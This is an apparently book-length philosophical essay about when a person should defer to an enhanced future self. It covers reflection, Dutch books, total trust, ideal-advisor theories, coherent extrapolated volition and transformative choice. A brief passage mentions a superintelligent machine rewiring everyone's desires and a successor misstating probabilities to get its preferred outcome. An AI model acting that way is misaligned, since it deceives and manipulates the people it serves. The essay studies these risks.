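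The reflection principle has absurd consequences in some cases. Briggs (2009) distinguishes six types of these cases in *Distorted Reflection*. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. By the principle, someone who knows she is about to take LSQ should already be 99% confident that she can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this dinner, remembering only that you have spaghetti for about one dinner in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.10, but that gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

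In Patrick Maher's example, a magician named Persi probably knows how a fair coin landed and is so eloquent that he will convince you of whatever he says. In Briggs's version, he has a 0.9 chance of knowing, and otherwise he guesses and is right half the time. If he says "heads", you will become certain of it, although the probability you now assign to heads, given that he says so, should be only 0.95. The enhanced Mara might be as persuasive as Persi, and she could persuade herself before anyone else.

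Briggs adds a case closer to Mara's. An agnostic expects that studying at a certain university would make her believe in God. She should already lean towards belief if the teaching would help her notice evidence she now misses, but she should ignore the prediction if the teaching would merely lower her standards. Mara's treatment could do either, or some of both.

Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would derange him. He generalised the principle and defended it without relying on Dutch books. Most philosophers still find it implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*.

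That leaves the problem of what is wrong with the bets. Christensen answered that they exploit a disagreement between one person's beliefs at two times, which is no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. A bookmaker could also profit by buying a ticket from Mara and selling it at a higher price to her more optimistic brother. Briggs thinks this answer goes too far, because people can't plan unless their earlier and later beliefs fit together better than those of two strangers. Christensen's answer would also undermine the similar argument for conditionalization, the rule that someone who learns a fact should adopt the credences she previously had on the supposition that it was true.

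Briggs instead distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, but someone who believes that some of her beliefs contradict each other is only doubting herself, and she may have good evidence for it. The Dutch book against someone who breaks the reflection principle works because she suspects that she will later respond badly to her evidence. If Mara has reason to suspect that the treatment will make her do this, her suspicion is rational even though a bookmaker could profit from it.

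*Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that Briggs's test for distinguishing self-doubt from incoherence is too strict and classifies some self-doubt as incoherence. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* interprets Dutch book arguments differently, so that the argument for reflection fails and the argument for conditionalization may or may not succeed. These disputes matter little for Mara's decision, because the critics all agree that she needn't believe something merely because a treatment would make her believe it.

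### Correcting for a possible fault

Briggs shows that the principle does hold for someone who is certain that she will respond to true evidence by conditionalization. Anyone less certain should make a correction:

credence now in A, given a later credence of *x* = *x* − *D*

Here *D* is the amount by which Mara expects *x* to exceed what her later evidence supports. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the treatment leaves her calibrated, so that 99% of the claims she gives a probability of 0.99 are true, as are 1% of the claims she gives 0.01. In that case, she is equally likely to report 0.99 or 0.01 for the additive. The other possibility, with a 0.1 chance, is that the treatment makes her report 0.99 whatever the truth.

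| Outcome | Probability | Probability that this happens and the additive is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, reports 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.4455 |
| Faulty, reports 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0500 |
| Calibrated, reports 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 |

A report of 0.99 has a total probability of 0.55, and the additive is harmless in 0.4955 of that. Given such a report, Mara's present credence should therefore be 0.4955 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.90. Briggs's formula gives the same answer. The report raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.18. If there is a fault, the report is worthless and her credence should stay at 0.5, which is 0.49 below the report. So *D* is about 0.18 × 0.49, or 0.09. (These are the credences that the bookmaker exploited.)

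She can take a report of 0.01 at face value, because the faulty successor never reports that value. She can also detect the fault from her own forecast. She expects her later credence to average 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.549, although it is 0.5 now. If she expects a treatment to shift her opinion in a particular direction but can't say what evidence would justify the shift, she is expecting a distortion.

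The correction is much larger for surprising claims. If Mara initially gave the additive only a 0.1 chance of being harmless, a calibrated successor would report 0.99 only about 9% of the time, while a faulty one would do so as often as before. The same report should then raise her credence only to about 0.50. This is unfortunate, because she wants a successor in large part for its surprising conclusions.

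### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The reflection principle can also fail when nothing is wrong with the expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert modest if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference.

Suppose the laboratory's data on the additive are too hard for Mara to interpret, but she knows that a sound reasoner would end up with a credence of 0.9 in its being harmless if it is harmless, and 0.2 if it isn't. The enhanced Mara reasons soundly and arrives at 0.9. She can't rule out a slip, though, so she leaves a 0.1 chance that the sound answer is 0.2. If the old Mara supposes that the sound answer is 0.9, her credence that the additive is harmless should be 1, not 0.9, because a sound reasoner would reach 0.9 only if it were harmless. She is supposing that the enhanced Mara's answer is the sound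 one, which the enhanced Mara herself doesn't know. The same mismatch arises with any expert who is unsure that her own answer is sound, so the reflection principle would let Mara defer only to a successor without such doubts.

Some philosophers have therefore suggested adopting the opinion that the expert would have after learning that its opinion was the expert one. In this example that opinion is 1, as it should be. But Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. Imagine an adviser whose credence that the additive is harmless is 0.2 if it is harmless and 0.8 if it isn't. Anyone who learned the adviser's credence, including the adviser itself, could work out the truth. Mara can therefore satisfy the rule while knowing that the adviser always gives the false answer the higher credence.

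### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between these two, which they call total trust. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*:

Mara's estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t* ≥ *t*

An estimate of *X* is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. *X* might be the number of illnesses the additive would prevent. For a yes-or-no claim, *X* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false, so the estimate is the credence. The modest reasoner passes, because if its credence that the additive is harmless is at least 0.9, Mara's is 1. The misleading adviser fails, because if its credence is at least 0.8, Mara's is 0.

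The main result is that Mara totally trusts an expert exactly when, for every possible choice, she expects to do at least as well by letting its probabilities determine the decision as by using her own. Dorst and colleagues compare this to granting power of attorney. If she had to bet at even odds on whether the additive was harmless, she would lose every time by following the misleading adviser, but break even on average by choosing for herself.

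Trusting an expert about every yes-or-no claim isn't enough to justify letting it decide. Suppose the additive could turn out to be excellent, slightly harmful or very harmful, which Mara values at 29, −3 and −13. Her probabilities for these outcomes are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so using the additive has an expected value of −0.26 for her. Dorst and colleagues construct an expert that she could trust about every yes-or-no claim, but that would favour using the additive whichever of three possible sets of opinions it had. She would therefore expect to lose by letting it decide.

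Mara's possibly faulty successor also fails the condition, because a report of 0.99 justifies a credence of only 0.90. Whether Mara should let the successor decide about the additive depends on the stakes. There is a 0.4955 chance that the successor reports 0.99 and the additive is harmless, and a 0.0545 chance that she reports 0.99 and it is harmful.

- If using a harmless additive gains 1 and using a harmful one costs 1, delegating is worth 0.4955 − 0.0545, or about 0.44. Deciding now at a credence of 0.5 is worth 0.
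- If using a harmful one costs 19, a successor who is 99% confident will still use it. Delegating is then worth 0.4955 − 19 × 0.0545 = −0.54, so Mara should refuse the additive herself.

The council could therefore follow the successor's advice when a mistake would be cheap and require an independent test when it would be expensive.

Many experts deserve trust only on some questions. In Dorst and colleagues' example, you defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Even on a single question, a somewhat overconfident expert can deserve total trust. *Local Trust* describes an expert called Alice who is overconfident when she says 75%. Whatever the payoffs, you still do better to let her decide. This can happen when her higher reports make up for the error. Suppose an expert says 75% half the time and 90% the other half, and the claim is true in 70%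 of the first cases and 95% of the second. Across all reports of 75% or more, the claim is true 82.5% of the time, which is above 75%, so the expert still deserves total trust.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure, so a good score on one measure doesn't establish total trust. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a credence and the truth (1 or 0), where lower is better. Mara's credence of 0.5 about the additive scores 0.25. She expects her possibly faulty successor to score 0.058, but she would still be wrong to let the successor decide when a mistake means a loss of 19. If the clinic tells her only patients' average scores, she should ask how often the patients were wrong when they were almost certain.

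### Whose values the decision serves

The link between total trust and delegation holds only if the expert chooses by the utilities of the person who defers. In Dorst and colleagues' model, the expert contributes only probabilities, and the payoffs belong to the person deciding whether to delegate.

Suppose the enhanced Mara predicts the effects of every project perfectly but now wants prestige. She knows that repairing old pipes would prevent more illness than building a famous new treatment plant, and she builds the plant. Mara could totally trust her successor's probabilities and still have good reason not to let her choose. (Whether the successor might also be right about what is good needs separate treatment.)

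One way round this is for the successor to state how likely each project is to prevent illness, and for the council to apply the values that Mara wrote down before the treatment. The program that schedules blood deliveries does much the same when it scores the new planner's schedules itself. But Mara's council would have to rely on her successor's probabilities, and a successor who wanted the plant could misstate them to get it. The council would therefore need evidence of her honesty as well as her accuracy.

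### Confidence is not evidence of reliability

If Mara asked patients who have had a small dose whether their judgement had improved, she would learn almost nothing from their confidence. Dorst and colleagues point out that, by the standard measures of accuracy, anyone with consistent probabilities expects them to be more accurate than any other particular set. A person on LSQ who believes she can fly expects that belief to be more accurate than her doctor's belief that she can't. Sound and faulty successors would both endorse their own judgement, so Mara can't use the endorsement to tell them apart. She also shouldn't count a successor's admission of some doubt against her, since a modest expert can deserve total trust.

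The successor's reliability is how often she is right when she claims a given level of confidence, and other people can measure it. Mara's colleagues could test a treated person on claims whose truth they already know, and they should include false ones. They would learn very little about the fault in the example from a true claim, because calibrated and faulty successors would both almost certainly report 0.99. If a treated person gave 0.99 to a false claim, the probability of that fault would rise from 0.1 to about 0.92, because a calibrated person does so only 1 time in 100. If she gave it 0.01, they could rule out that fault.

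Milder overconfidence takes more claims to detect. Suppose a treated person assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of thirty unrelated claims, and all of them are true. If only 90% of such claims were really true, that would happen about 4% of the time, but if 97% were true, it would happen about 40% of the time. With a hundred correct claims, the 40% falls to about 5%. The colleagues should score the answers against a sealed answer key before they hear any explanations, since someone as persuasive as Persi might talk them into changing the key.

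The hardest problem is that Mara wants a successor to judge claims that people can't already judge themselves, and those claims are hard to check. She can partly solve this by choosing questions whose answers will be known later. For example, a treated engineer and Mara's colleagues could each predict the results of twenty filter trials that will take six months. If the engineer's predictions are much more accurate, Mara has evidence of better judgement even if nobody else can follow the reasoning. That evidence would apply only to filters and to that dose, though, so she would need further trials before relying on the full treatment or on her successor's opinion of an additive whose harm might take twenty years to appear.

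## How far to accept the successor's judgement of what is good

Mara's colleagues can check her successor's predictions about filters against the results, but they have no similar way to check her successor's opinions about what is worth doing. Suppose the enhanced Mara concludes that preventing illness matters less than she used to think, and that people's freedom to run their own risks matters more. She may have discovered something that the old Mara was too ignorant or confused to see, or the treatment may simply have changed her values.

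How far Mara accepts her successor's judgement of what is good affects whether she should have the treatment. Suppose she gives her goals a 0.5 chance of staying as they are, a 0.2 chance of changing because she understands more, and a 0.3 chance of changing for some other reason. If she scores unchanged goals at 100 and every change at 0, the treatment is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and she should refuse it. But her present values may include a wish to correct her own mistakes about what matters. If that leads her to score a change that comes from better understanding at 80, the treatment is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 66, and she should accept it.

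### Giving authority to an idealised self

An idealised self is the person one would be with more information, better reasoning and more time to reflect. People appeal to this idea whenever they ask what they would think if they were less angry or knew the facts. Some philosophers go further and use the idealised self to define what is good for a person, in theories called full-information or ideal-advisor theories.

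Peter Railton (1986) holds that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are what is good for him. The informed self advises the actual self, who need not copy it. A fully informed Mara would have no use for a course in statistics, but she might well want the actual Mara to take one.

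Michael Smith (1994) applies a similar idea to reasons for action. On his theory, Mara has reason to do what she would want her actual self to do if she were fully rational. Smith adds that all fully rational agents would converge, meaning they would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. He thinks people reason about their desires by trying to make them more coherent as a whole, and that anyone who did this perfectly would end up with the same desires. As evidence, he points out that moral argument has often produced agreement. This is fairly weak evidence, because the people who agreed all had human brains and had often influenced one another. Smith accepts that if rational agents would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

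If Smith is right, a change in Mara's values that came from better reasoning would bring her closer to what everyone has reason to want. Railton's theory allows different things to be good for different people. On either theory, the enhanced Mara's opinion is at best evidence of what her idealised self would think, because she knows more than the old Mara but far from everything, and the treatment may have introduced faults.

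### Can one mind know enough to advise?

David Velleman (1988) objected to an earlier theory of this type, which held that the good is what people would want after considering all the relevant facts as vividly as possible. He argued that the same facts can affect someone's desires differently depending on how she represents them. Mara's reaction to an outbreak, for example, may depend on whether she reads a table of cases or pictures the ward. Both representations can be accurate and neither is neutral, so "full information" may not settle what she would want.

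David Sobel (1994) asked how an adviser could know what every possible life is like. Reports might fail to convey what living each one is like. If the adviser lived each life in turn, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones, so the order could change her verdict. She also could not experience the life of someone who has never heard of any other way of living. She could forget each life before starting the next, but then she would have to recover all the memories together at the end, and one mind may be unable to hold and compare them. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might regard our present condition as we regard severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

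Connie Rosati (1995) doubts that such an adviser would still be anyone in particular. A timid person and a bold one appreciate different things, and a character able to appreciate everything might have too little in common with either to speak for them. Rosati also argues, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose Mara learned that her informed self would want her to give up engineering. If that self had lost the ideals that made Mara an engineer, she could reasonably ask why its wishes should matter to her.

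The best reply to Sobel is that Mara usually has to compare only two or three options, not rank every possible life. An adviser could compare them by understanding why people respond to them as they do, without living through each one. What is good for a person may also be vague in places, like the number of grains that make a heap of sand. The worry about brain damage assumes that the adviser would judge our lives by how far they fall short of her own. An adviser who reasoned without error might well correct for the human tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

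In a thesis on Rosati's objections, Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. An adviser who started with all of Mara's motives would also start with her ideals, and could properly answer questions about what kind of person she should be. This helps only if the adviser still holds those ideals after becoming informed.

These objections are stronger against using the idealised self to define the good than against using it as a source of advice. Mara can learn from someone who knows somewhat more than she does, even if nobody could know everything. But Sobel's point about order also applies to ordinary reflection.

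### Two routes, two answers

Twelve households outside Mara's town drink from private wells that contain arsenic. The owners understand the risk and refuse to connect to the town's supply. Should the council seal the wells anyway? Mara believes that people should prevent serious illness when it is cheap to do so, and that nobody should force protection on adults who understand and accept a risk. She has never had to choose between these principles.

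Suppose the enhanced Mara begins in the hospital. She spends months with people dying of cancers caused by arsenic, and by the time she meets the well owners, their reasons sound to her like what people say before they fall ill. She gives up her objection to force and concludes that the council should seal the wells.

Suppose she begins with the households instead. She learns that the families dug the wells after the council cheated their grandparents, and that running their own farms without its help is central to their lives. When she later visits the hospital, the illness horrifies her, but she sees it as a risk that people may choose to take. She concludes that the council should leave the wells alone.

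By the end, both versions of Mara have met the same people and learned the same facts, and neither has made an error of logic. A simple model shows how the order could matter. In it, each of her two beliefs starts with a strength of 5, studying its subject adds 3, and she resolves any conflict by giving up the weaker belief. If she resolves it after her first few months, the belief whose subject she studied first has a strength of 8 and the other still has 5, so she gives up the other before it has a chance to grow stronger. Waiting until she has studied both subjects removes the effect of order, but in this case both beliefs reach 8 and she is left without an answer.

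Each version could also attribute the other's conclusion to bias. One would say the other had grown too fond of the families, and the other would reply that months among the dying would distort anyone's judgement.

### Why the facts don't select a route

Mara might hope that one of the routes is the proper way to reflect. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues against relying on that hope. He considers the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what she would value after some ideal procedure, and he tries to identify that procedure.

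Specifying it using the facts alone, for example by requiring full information, may not be enough, because both versions of Mara could have full information about the wells and still disagree. If what someone should want for its own sake doesn't follow from the facts she knows now, it won't follow when she knows them all. Requiring a calm mood, vivid imagination or a preference for simple principles would narrow the choice, but each requirement is already a judgement about how people ought to form values. Scientists have reason to prefer simple theories if simple theories are often true, but on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value for simple principles to match.

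He also imagines a novel that contains no false statements but turns altruistic readers into egoists. Some would call this brainwashing, while the readers would say the book had opened their eyes. Mara has to decide which description is right before she can decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

Another possibility is to use whichever procedure Mara now endorses. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about wells, and her present opinion of them could be wrong. Some people would endorse a procedure that protected their current beliefs from further evidence. It is also unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule all her others. If she learned that her favourite procedure would lead her to seal the wells, she might reasonably doubt the procedure.

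Mara's last option is to ask which procedure her idealised self would choose. This is circular, since she needs a procedure to find out who that self is. Nor is a procedure shown to be good because the person it produces approves of it, since successful brainwashing would pass the same test. Adding checks doesn't end the problem, because if ten copies of Mara reflected for a thousand years, someone could still ask why it wasn't a hundred copies for a million years.

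Carlsmith discusses two replies. Enough reflection might make the different procedures converge, or some disagreement might not matter, because all the plausible versions of Mara would agree on a great deal, such as that nobody should poison the wells. Another reply is that she can proceed in small steps, letting a slightly better rested and better informed Mara choose each next step. That is good advice while there are obvious faults to fix, but it becomes less useful once only the hard questions remain.

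Carlsmith concludes that a person can't always wait to find out what an ideal version of herself would value, and must partly create her values by choosing. On this view, her possible successors are advisers whom she may heed or ignore. One objection is that a choice guided by no standard looks arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how it could avoid being arbitrary, but he points out that the chooser isn't indifferent, as she would be when picking between two identical objects.

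### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had proposed a procedure that allows for such disagreements. He wanted to specify what a very powerful AI should do, and he didn't trust its programmers to write down the right moral principles. His proposal starts from a simple case in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In an important sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

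The AI would apply this idea to everyone alive, roughly as follows:

1. It models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".
3. It estimates how reliable each prediction is. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.
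4. It looks for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's volitions without strong opposition.
5. It acts on what coheres and leaves options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable. If the predictions are too chaotic, it stops or asks a programmer for help.

The wish to be a better person can overrule a present desire. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

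Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It also takes more agreement to steer the world towards one specific future than to rule one out. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, when Mara can't understand her successor's reasons, she could give more weight to a warning than to an instruction.

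Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend theories of this general type for powerful machines and argue that simpler goals would go badly wrong. For example, a machine told to satisfy as many human desires as possible might find it easiest to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. But they also quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned that people's goals are ambiguous. If so, there may be no single wish for the AI to extrapolate.

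Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be bad. If 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or veto the predicted outcome. But he refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected to get some of them wrong. He also changed his mind about the rules for coherence before finishing the paper, because he feared they would make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, keeps the basic condition that the AI acts only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would want the same thing. For instance, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagree about pizza toppings.

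The proposal still faces Carlsmith's problem, because someone has to choose the first procedure. Yudkowsky answers that this procedure only has to be good enough for asking people what better procedure they would want. He grants that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, and he would accept any of them that produced a good place to live. He gives no method for carrying out the extrapolation.

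He also warns against using the idea on other people. He thinks that if a friend has heard an argument and still disagrees, one should not claim to know what she really wants. The clinic therefore can't override Mara's refusal on the grounds that a wiser Mara would have said yes.

### What Mara should do about the wells

Mara could write instructions for the council before her treatment, in case her successor's opinion depends on the route she happens to take. She could choose from three plausible rules.

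| Rule | What the council does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the route she now endorses | Acts on the conclusion her successor reaches by that route | She may pick the route because she likes its conclusion |
| Act only where the routes agree | Offers free connections and publishes the test results, but seals nothing | Doing nothing may favour one side |
| Keep both options open | Lays a pipe to each house and postpones the decision about sealing | People may fall ill in the meantime |

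The rule of following her chosen route always gives an answer, and the answer is in some sense her own. The rule is most convincing if she can defend the route without mentioning wells. For example, she might say that one should always meet the people a decision would restrict before making it. But if she already knows which conclusion each route leads to, she is in effect choosing the conclusion when she picks the route.

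Acting only where her enhanced versions agree protects Mara from the chance effects of any one route. Both versions would give the owners accurate information, and both would pipe clean water to the local school, because its pupils never agreed to the risk. But they disagree about sealing the wells, so under this rule she would seal nothing, which is what one of them recommends. Any route she includes can also block an action, so a single route that passed through the novel about egoism could block everything. She has to decide which routes count, and she must rely partly on her present opinions to do so.

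Whether the council should keep both options open depends on how much harm waiting would do. If the wells cause one serious illness every five years, a two-year delay leads to 0.4 illnesses on average, which may be acceptable to avoid a mistake that nobody can undo. If they cause one a month, the same delay leads to 24, and postponing the decision is hard to distinguish from deciding not to seal the wells. The council could also make the decision easier to reverse by locking the wells instead of filling them with concrete.

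Mara can combine the rules. The council could immediately do whatever both versions would approve, postpone the rest while delay does little harm, and use her preferred route only if it has to decide. This limits how much depends on her preferred route, but doesn't show that the route is correct.

### If there is a fact about what is good, and if there isn't

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. According to the strongest form of moral realism, some things are good whatever anyone thinks, even after ideal reflection. The enhanced Mara could then be an expert on what is good, and how far to defer to her would depend on her reliability, as it does with facts about filters. If two routes disagreed, Mara should look for the fault in one of them, because exactly one is right on each yes-or-no question where they disagree, making their average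 accuracy on those questions only 50%. More reflection would be valuable because there is a truth to find. However, Mara can't measure moral reliability by scoring forecasts, and a realist also has to explain why reflection would lead people towards the truth.

Anti-realists deny that such facts exist. Mara could still be wrong about the arsenic level or hold conflicting beliefs, and her successor could help her correct these errors. But if two fully informed versions of her still disagreed, there might be no further fact about which was right, and Mara would partly be choosing what kind of person to become. Railton's and Smith's theories fall between these positions. In both, there are facts about what is good or what people have reason to do, but these facts depend on what idealised people would want.

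If Mara already has firm convictions, she can lose something by deferring to reflection, even if the routes don't converge. Suppose she is sure that the town's illnesses matter, and an arbitrary series of experiences would make her successor indifferent to them. By her current values that would be a real loss, even if no fact independent of anyone's attitudes made it one. She therefore can't justify deferring on the grounds that she gains if the routes converge and that no outcome is better than any other if they don't.

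How much Mara should defer therefore depends on how settled her own opinion is. She is sure that illness matters but torn about how to weigh it against freedom, so she has little to lose by letting her successor reconsider that balance. She could instruct the council to take her successor's advice on the wells seriously unless her successor can no longer see why anyone should worry about the arsenic.

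## Choosing when the change would alter what you want

Suppose Mara becomes fairly sure that after the treatment she would lose interest in water, take up pure mathematics and love it. She wouldn't have learned anything new about illness, so she has no reason to think the change would correct her present values. She now rates life as a mathematician at 0 and her current life as an engineer at 60. Her successor would rate them at 100 and 20. Mara has to decide whose ratings to use, and whether she can know her successor's.

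### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this kind of calculation doesn't work for some choices. In *The Transformative Experience*, she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, and you would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is wonderful. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one (Paul 2019), so she asks how far you should rely on their testimony.

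Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose by expected utility, you must assign a value to each outcome.
2. In many personal choices, that value depends on what living through the outcome would be like for you.
3. Some experiences differ so much from anything you have had that you can't know this beforehand, so you can't assign the value.
4. Some of them also change your deepest preferences, so even if you could assign a value, you wouldn't know which preferences to use.

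Eating durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time teaches you a new taste but doesn't change your priorities. Becoming a vampire or a parent can both teach you what a new experience is like and change your priorities.

Paul proposes that people make such choices for the sake of discovery, which she calls revelation. Mara would ask whether she wants to find out what the enhanced life is like and what she would come to care about, rather than whether she would enjoy it. If discovery is worth *r* to her, the treatment is worth 100*p* + *r*, where *p* is the probability that her goals survive. At *p* = 0.5, she should accept if *r* is more than 10. But a treatment that made her cruel could offer just as much discovery, so she still needs some idea of how bad the result might be.

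Paul's argument also applies to some of Mara's numbers more than others. Mara gives the mathematician's life 0 mainly because more people would fall ill, and she can judge that without knowing how it feels to do brilliant mathematics. The successor's 100 is much harder for her to estimate.

### Decisions that change the person deciding

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Very small decisions include picking one of several identical tins of soup. She called the very big ones "opting". Someone who opts knowingly makes a choice that will change her core beliefs and desires and that she can't undo. She may long be haunted by the life she turned down.

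Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting, in which a change seems to overtake a person, and with drifting, in which a person reaches a new life through small steps without ever facing the decision. Mara would be opting if she accepted the full treatment, but drifting if she took slightly larger doses each month without asking where they led.

Ullmann-Margalit used the term "rationality base" for the resources people draw on when they decide, such as their beliefs and preferences. A cost-benefit analysis of a big decision has to use the same base that the decision would change (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. He now approved of preferences he had once not wanted to have. She asks on whose behalf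 anyone could say that he had chosen rightly.

Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, replies that cases like Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's pose no problem for standard theories of rational choice, because the event that transforms the person comes after the choice. She is more interested in choices that themselves change who someone is. Mara can treat her new values as another consequence of the treatment and evaluate them by her present ones. That gives her an answer, but it doesn't explain why her present values should have all the authority.

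### Estimating from similar cases

Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman (2020) answered Paul's point about novelty with a computer model of someone deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar yellow grape. The model sorts food into levels, from food in general to categories such as fruit, subcategories such as grapes, and individual items. It assumes that shape is a good guide to taste and colour is not. The simulated person has already eaten green grapes and green broccoli. Because the yellow grape is shaped like a green grape, the model predicts that it will taste like one and gives it nearly the same value.

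If an item belongs to a new category, the person can also draw on her general attitude to new things:

value of a new item = value of its expected taste + value of novelty

Novelty has negative value for someone who dislikes surprises. Some new experiences are also harder to judge than others. Mara already enjoys solving equations, so she can partly imagine a career in mathematics. But an enhanced mind might belong to a category she has no examples of, and Zimmerman and Ullman concede that their model would be hard to apply to a choice such as trading one sense for another.

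Mara can use other people's testimony in a similar way. If a former patient was once much like her, his satisfaction is some evidence of how satisfied she would be, even though he can't convey what his new life feels like. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) defends treating one's future values like any other uncertainty. If Mara thought there was a 0.8 chance that her successor would rate the new life at 110 and a 0.2 chance of a rating of 60, she could use the weighted average, 100.

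Paul objects that someone who chooses this way relies on statistics about strangers instead of imagining her own future, so the choice is not authentically hers. That may be a loss, but people accept it when they choose an operation by its success rate, and Mara has already found that her imagination is a poor guide.

### How people weigh their future preferences

Knowing the successor's values doesn't tell Mara how much they should count. Zimmerman and Ullman also tested how people handle this, using the formula:

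value of a future = (1 − α) × its value to the future self + α × its value to the present self

At α = 0 only the future self's preferences count, and at α = 1 only the present self's do. Participants imagined choosing between two doors, one leading to a mild electric shock and the other to a puppy. Before choosing, they could press a button that would change them for five minutes.

- When the button would make the puppy even more enjoyable, 71% pressed it.
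- When it would make the shock more enjoyable than the puppy, 48% did.
- In a version where they didn't know which door was which, the button would make them certain that the puppy was on the left, without showing whether it was. Only about a third pressed it.

Zimmerman and Ullman estimated α at about 0.1 from the even split over the shock. Participants typically rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65. If the button raised the shock's rating to 90, someone with those ratings would be indifferent when 90(1 − α) − 65α = 70, or α = 0.13. But the split would be the same if half the participants cared only about their future preferences and the other half only about their present ones.

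An α of 0.1 would favour Mara's treatment, since 0.9 × 100 is 90. However, liking shocks for five minutes would not threaten anyone's life's work. People also seemed to value their existing preferences and beliefs, whatever these were, so Zimmerman and Ullman added a term for how different the new self would be. This term can count against a change even if the new self would be happier. They then asked another group to imagine a device that could trade intelligence for happiness, or happiness for intelligence. Most people did not choose the happiest self: 50.5% chose no change, 28% chose to be happier and less intelligent, and 21.5% chose to be more intelligent and less happy.

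### Giving weight to both selves

These experiments show what people choose, not what they ought to choose. Relying only on present values can be foolish. One example, from Oxford University Press, is a Disney World pass that becomes valid when you turn 80. If you love Disney World now and consider only your present values, you will pay a high price for a pass you probably won't enjoy at that age.

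Pettigrew suggests that a person decide as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Pettigrew developed the idea after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. The method works like this:

1. For each possible outcome, list the selves that would exist in it and how highly each would value it.
2. Take a weighted average of those values, with weights that add up to 1.
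3. Multiply each average by the present self's probability for that outcome, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

The present self needs only her own probabilities, because they already reflect whatever she has learned from her other selves. But her future selves could reasonably complain if she ignored their values.

Suppose Mara gives her successor a weight of *w* and her present self a weight of 1 − *w*. Accepting is then worth 0 × (1 − *w*) + 100*w* = 100*w*. The value of declining depends on whether Mara counts her successor's opinion of declining.

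| Successor's opinion of declining | Value of declining | Mara accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 60(1 − *w*) + 20*w* = 60 − 40*w* | *w* > 3/7, or about 0.43 |
| Doesn't count | 60 | *w* > 0.6 |

Pettigrew's method leaves out the successor's rating of declining, because that successor never exists if Mara declines. In his example, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. She now rates conservation at 5 and police work at 3, but if she joined the police she would come to rate conservation at 1 and police work at 10. His method values conservation at 5 and ignores the 1, because she would keep her present values if she chose conservation. Ignoring her past selves, she should join the police if her future self has a weight of more than 2/7.

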